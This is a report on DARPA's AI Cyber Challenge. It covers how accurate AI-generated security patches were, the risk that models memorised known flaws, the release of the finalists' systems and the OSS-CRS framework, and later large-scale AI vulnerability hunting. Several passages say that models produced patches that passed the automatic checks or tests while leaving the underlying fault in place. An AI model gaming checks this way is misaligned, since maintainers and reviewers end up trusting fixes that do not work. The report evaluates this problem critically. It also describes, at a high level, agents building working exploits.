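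Both agents produced many patches that looked correct but were not. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but security experts who read them rejected 20 (38%). For MultiRetrieval, they rejected 26 of 57 (46%). Some rejected patches treated only the symptom, for instance by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others changed what the program did. A patch to libavif, an image library, stopped a crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours.

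The contest systems correctly fixed 16 flaws that neither agent could. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits also had lower error rates, with 16% and 21% of their counted patches wrong. These rates are not strictly comparable with the re-runs because they come from contest submissions, which the systems had already filtered. Still, extra checks probably helped, as the more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review its own failures.

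Nine flaws that the agents fixed in the laboratory went unpatched in the contest. In one case, Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw and used most of that time compiling Wireshark. The agent it was running, MultiRetrieval, could fix the flaw when it had enough time.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

In January 2024, before the rules were final, Trail of Bits warned in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* that a system could score well by recalling a known flaw but do badly on new code. DARPA's sample challenge put a Linux flaw disclosed in 2021 back into the kernel, and commercial models had almost certainly seen such flaws in training, often along with blog posts explaining them. Trail of Bits asked DARPA not to use flaws disclosed before the models' training data ended, and to keep at least 65% of the projects secret until each stage began.

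DARPA adopted much of this advice. In its semifinal guide, it promised that fewer than a third of the planted flaws would be based on existing ones. However, teams knew about Linux, Jenkins and Nginx in advance, and only SQLite and Tika were new to them. For the final, the organisers disclosed no projects beforehand and wrote most of the flaws by hand, using old ones as inspiration.

In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, judged the six new flaws planted in his project straightforward. Three were nearly the same error, in handlers for invented network protocols. He had heard that the organisers originally planned to reinsert old flaws, and he did not know why they had not done so for curl. A likely reason is that the models may have memorised the old flaws.

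His verdict applies to spotting the flaws in the source code, but the systems also had to trigger them. Zhang and colleagues found that neither the fuzzers nor any contest system triggered two of the six curl flaws. An input had to pass through encryption or similar calculations to reach those two, and the models kept getting the arithmetic wrong.

The handwritten flaws largely rule out the explanation that models were recalling published bugs. Models could still benefit from training on the original projects, since an unfamiliar protocol handler in curl might stand out. The real-world vulnerabilities are better evidence against recall, because no published account of them existed.

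### How much of the result came from the models

The teams that spent more on models generally scored higher. The finalists' order by model spending matches the final standings, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain swap places. Team Atlanta, which finished first, spent the most on both models and cloud computing. But a system that crashed stopped both spending and scoring, so crashes alone would produce much of the link between spending and score.

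A proper test would run the same systems with and without their models, or with cheaper ones, on equal hardware. Nobody did this during the contest, and Zhang and colleagues considered it too expensive for their study.

The evidence that the models helped is strongest for patching. All seven systems relied on them to write patches, so few if any of the 43 repairs would have been made without model access. The re-runs suggest that the models contributed less to finding flaws. Fuzzing could account for more than half of the planted flaws, and models probably account for most of the 22 it missed.

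That contribution sometimes cost little. 42-b3yond-6ug spent very little on models, yet it came second in finding flaws and was one of the six systems that found at least seven flaws the fuzzers could not. Part of its success came from improvements to fuzzing that used no models. Its score suggests that a good fuzzing system with a little model use could find about as many flaws as the far more expensive agents that other teams built.

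## What happened after the systems were made public

### The open-source requirement

Teams could accept semifinal prize money or compete in the final only if they agreed to publish their systems. Under DARPA's rules, each finalist had two weeks after the final to release both its semifinal and its final system. The licence had to be one approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that decides which licences count as open source. If a team failed to publish, DARPA could release the system itself. Teams did not have to agree to publish to receive the $1 million small-business prizes.

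The rule covered the code a team wrote for the contest and any model it trained. In its guide to the final, DARPA offered the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse, as a template for code and named OpenMDW as a possible licence for models. Teams had to publish a custom model's design and weights but could keep the training data private if the organisers had access to it. The part about models had little effect because only Team Atlanta used a fine-tuned model in the scored round.

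DARPA exempted outside commercial products from the release requirement, including the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The teams could not have published these models anyway, because they never had the weights. Anyone who runs a released system must therefore pay for model use or switch to another model, such as an open one on their own hardware.

### The releases

Four teams released their systems on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA named the winners, and DARPA promised that the other three would follow within weeks. The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven teams' semifinal and final code. It also offers the challenges, the scoring software, the program that received the systems' submissions, and SHERPA, a tool that writes fuzzing harnesses.

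The archive does not list the telemetry, which DARPA had also promised to release. These activity logs, which the systems sent to the organisers, include the prompts to the models and the models' responses. They are probably the best record of which tasks the models did well, so the companies' contribution is harder to judge without them.

### Why the released code was hard to run

More than six months after the final, the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from Georgia Tech, examined the code of all seven systems. They had a reason to stress the problem because they were presenting their own remedy, but anyone can check most of their findings in the published code.

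The main obstacle to running the published systems was that teams had written them for an Azure environment that the organisers provided and then shut down after the final. Each team had $100,000 of Azure use for development, on top of its budgets for the competition rounds, so it had little reason to economise. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it calls Azure's own software to add machines as it runs.

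Model costs were another obstacle. In the scored round, the budget for model use averaged about $940 per challenge, and Chin and colleagues warn that a system without a spending cap can use more than $1,000 an hour.

The systems' components were also hard to separate. A researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzer with the patching component of Trail of Bits' Buttercup would have to rewrite one of them inside the other. The table lists the options for running each system on one machine and Chin and colleagues' count of its containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run.

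| System | Team | Containers | On one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 9 or more | No |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 14 or more | Standalone version |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 1 | Standalone version |
| Fuzzing Brain | Fuzzing Brain | 4 | Standalone version |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 53 | Setup guide |
| Bug Buster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 16 | No |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 3 or more | No |

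Trail of Bits made the standalone version of Buttercup after the contest. The competition version ran on a cluster of cloud machines, which its operators had to set up with special deployment software. The standalone version is smaller, runs from start to finish on a single computer, and accepts new projects.

Few of the teams have kept their code up to date. In a conference talk also titled *OSS-CRS*, Chin (2026) classed two of the seven code repositories as archived, three as inactive and two as active. Without maintenance, this kind of code stops working fairly quickly because the model companies keep changing their interfaces and retiring old models.

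### OSS-CRS: a common way to run the systems

The Georgia Tech group's remedy, OSS-CRS, is a framework for running other people's cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer. It accepts any project in the OSS-Fuzz format, which the final also used, so it works with more than 1,000 open-source projects. A user writes one configuration file and runs three commands. The first builds the system's tools, which the user can reuse on later projects. The second compiles the program being tested, and the third starts the search for vulnerabilities.

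Each system runs in its own containers with fixed limits on processors, memory and model spending. All model requests go through a relay that tracks their cost and blocks further requests once the budget is spent. The relay also translates model names, so the user can redirect a request for "claude-sonnet" to another company's model, or to one on a local server, without changing the system's code. This makes the companies' models much easier to replace, although instructions written for one model may work less well with another.

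Several systems can work on the same program by exchanging files through a shared folder. For example, one system may find an input that crashes the program, and another may use that input to write a patch. To test the patch, OSS-CRS restores a saved copy of the compiled program, applies the patch, recompiles only what it needs to, and runs the usual checks.

Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding subsystems to OSS-CRS in about eight person-days. They left out a few components, including one that had produced 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest. They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects using one 32-core machine, limited to 24 hours per project and $50 of model use per run.

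Atlantis found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. By the time the paper came out in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the 10 and confirmed a fourth, and had not yet responded to the other six reports. If each project took one run, the models cost at most $400, or $40 per bug. That excludes the cost of the computer and the researchers' time, but it suggests that Atlantis can find real bugs for a small fraction of its contest budget.

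In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, adopted OSS-CRS as a project. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reported that Team Atlanta had by then used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the PHP programming language and U-Boot, a program that starts many embedded devices. He did not say how many had been fixed.

### Flaws found and fixed in real software

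In August 2025, DARPA said the 18 real-world vulnerabilities from the final were still being disclosed to maintainers. The maintainers of one C project had already found and patched one of them independently. DARPA does not seem to have published a later count of how many were fixed.

DARPA and ARPA-H offered finalists $1.4 million for work on important real-world software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the scheme paid at most $10,000 for work on any one project and $200,000 to any one team. By the time it closed in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the Redis data store, and had earned $830,000.

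That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. DARPA may have paid per vulnerability, or several teams may have earned the maximum on the same project. Cybersecurity Dive does not report how many of the 83 vulnerabilities the maintainers fixed. DARPA probably has that number, because it tracked the teams' dealings with maintainers.

Theori has turned its work into a commercial product called Xint. The best-known flaw linked to it is Copy Fail, which lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control. The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"* reports that Xint Code found the flaw in about an hour by using a language model to examine the kernel. Linux developers have since patched it. The company's September 2026 press release, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire), also reports three bugs that crashed the Android version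 of the Signal messaging app, and says Signal's developers fixed them in release 8.11. DARPA has now selected Xint to examine messaging apps used by the military.

These fixes are evidence that the commercial product works, but not necessarily that the RoboDuck code Theori released in 2025 does. The same problem arises with Trail of Bits, which works with the US health department on flaws in medical devices. The company told Cybersecurity Dive that the project had fixed many of these flaws, but it built an entirely new system for the job because device makers usually supply compiled programs, while the contest systems read source code.

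Trail of Bits also works with OpenAI, one of the contest's donors. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint project, announced in June, in which the firm's engineers used OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. They found hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches merged, far more confirmed repair work than any report documents for the released systems. OpenAI also gives the participating projects model credits. The announcement does not mention AIxCC or Buttercup, so if the contest contributed, it was probably through the engineers' experience.

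Operators of critical infrastructure, the users DARPA most wanted to reach, have been slow to adopt the technology. A Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how such a system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission.

### Faulty patches remain a problem

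AI bug reports can create work for maintainers, even when the reports are valid. Chin and colleagues note that curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Developers of FFmpeg, a video tool, complained that Google was sending them valid bug reports without patches. A system that supplies both a proof of the bug and a patch could save maintainers work if the patch is correct.

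Team Atlanta reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check, according to Diecks. Error rates in the earlier laboratory re-runs were similar. The team also tried generating patches by several methods and selecting the one most likely to be correct, which did at least as well as the best single method but still required human review. OpenSSF plans to have people check findings and patches before they reach maintainers.

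Specialised patching systems may not have much advantage over general coding tools. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 19 Java flaws from the contest. Claude Code, a general tool, repaired 16, while the best specialised design repaired 13 but used fewer tokens. The researchers, from the university that led Fuzzing Brain, rebuilt the specialised designs themselves and did not test the finalists' systems. They also counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the tests, so a manual review would probably lower both figures.

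Results were worse for harder flaws. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, including Copy Fail. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

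The 1Password team chose flaws whose official fixes were complicated, so its results do not apply to routine bugs such as a missing length check. Language models did most of the grading, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. The team's case study covers two patches from Patch the Planet, where engineers review the work, so human review may not catch everything.

### The released systems beside those of late 2026

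The AI companies now run their own systems for finding and fixing flaws, on a much larger scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run had confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them, for $1.2 million in model use. Each flaw let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that the model was unreleased and its agents built a working attack for every flaw, at about $1,280 each.

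That cost per flaw is close to what Trail of Bits spent in the 2025 final, about $1,400 including cloud computing. But OpenAI's system found far more flaws, and they were real flaws in the Linux kernel, one of the most closely examined programs in the world. Two years earlier, in the AIxCC semifinal, probably no team's system had worked properly on Linux. OpenAI's system generated the 948 patches, and kernel developers still have to decide which to accept.

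Better models account for at least part of the progress. OpenAI found that stronger models discovered more vulnerabilities, and Anthropic measured a similar jump in models' ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. On flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The finalists built their systems around models from 2025 and earlier, so those systems should also improve with newer models, but no published test has measured by how much.

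Some finalists argue that their tools are still the better choice for organisations with little money. A Trail of Bits director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude tokens without realising it and get little of use. The finalists stand to benefit from this comparison, and their own systems usually call the same companies' models, so any saving has to come from using those models less. Atlantis's $50 runs show that this is possible, though a fair comparison would require running both kinds of system on the same code.

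Filtering the results also takes a lot of work. In a 2026 pilot called MDASH, Microsoft and GitHub reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). The AIxCC systems did some of this filtering automatically by requiring an input that crashed the program. That method works well for memory errors but misses flaws that let an attacker in without causing a crash.

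### Unknown users and missing comparisons

There is no full count of who uses the released systems. Anyone can download the code without registering, and a company that uses it to fix its own software does not have to say so. Most of the published results come from DARPA, the teams and their business partners, all of whom have more reason to publicise successes than failures.

The field reports also lack a comparison group. No published study ran ordinary fuzzers or a general coding agent on the same 30 or more projects that the prize scheme covered, so some of the 83 flaws might have been found anyway. Maintainers independently fixed a flaw from the final, for example. OSS-CRS includes a plain fuzzer with no language model, so such a test would be fairly easy to run, but the 10 bugs that Chin and colleagues reported came from Atlantis alone.
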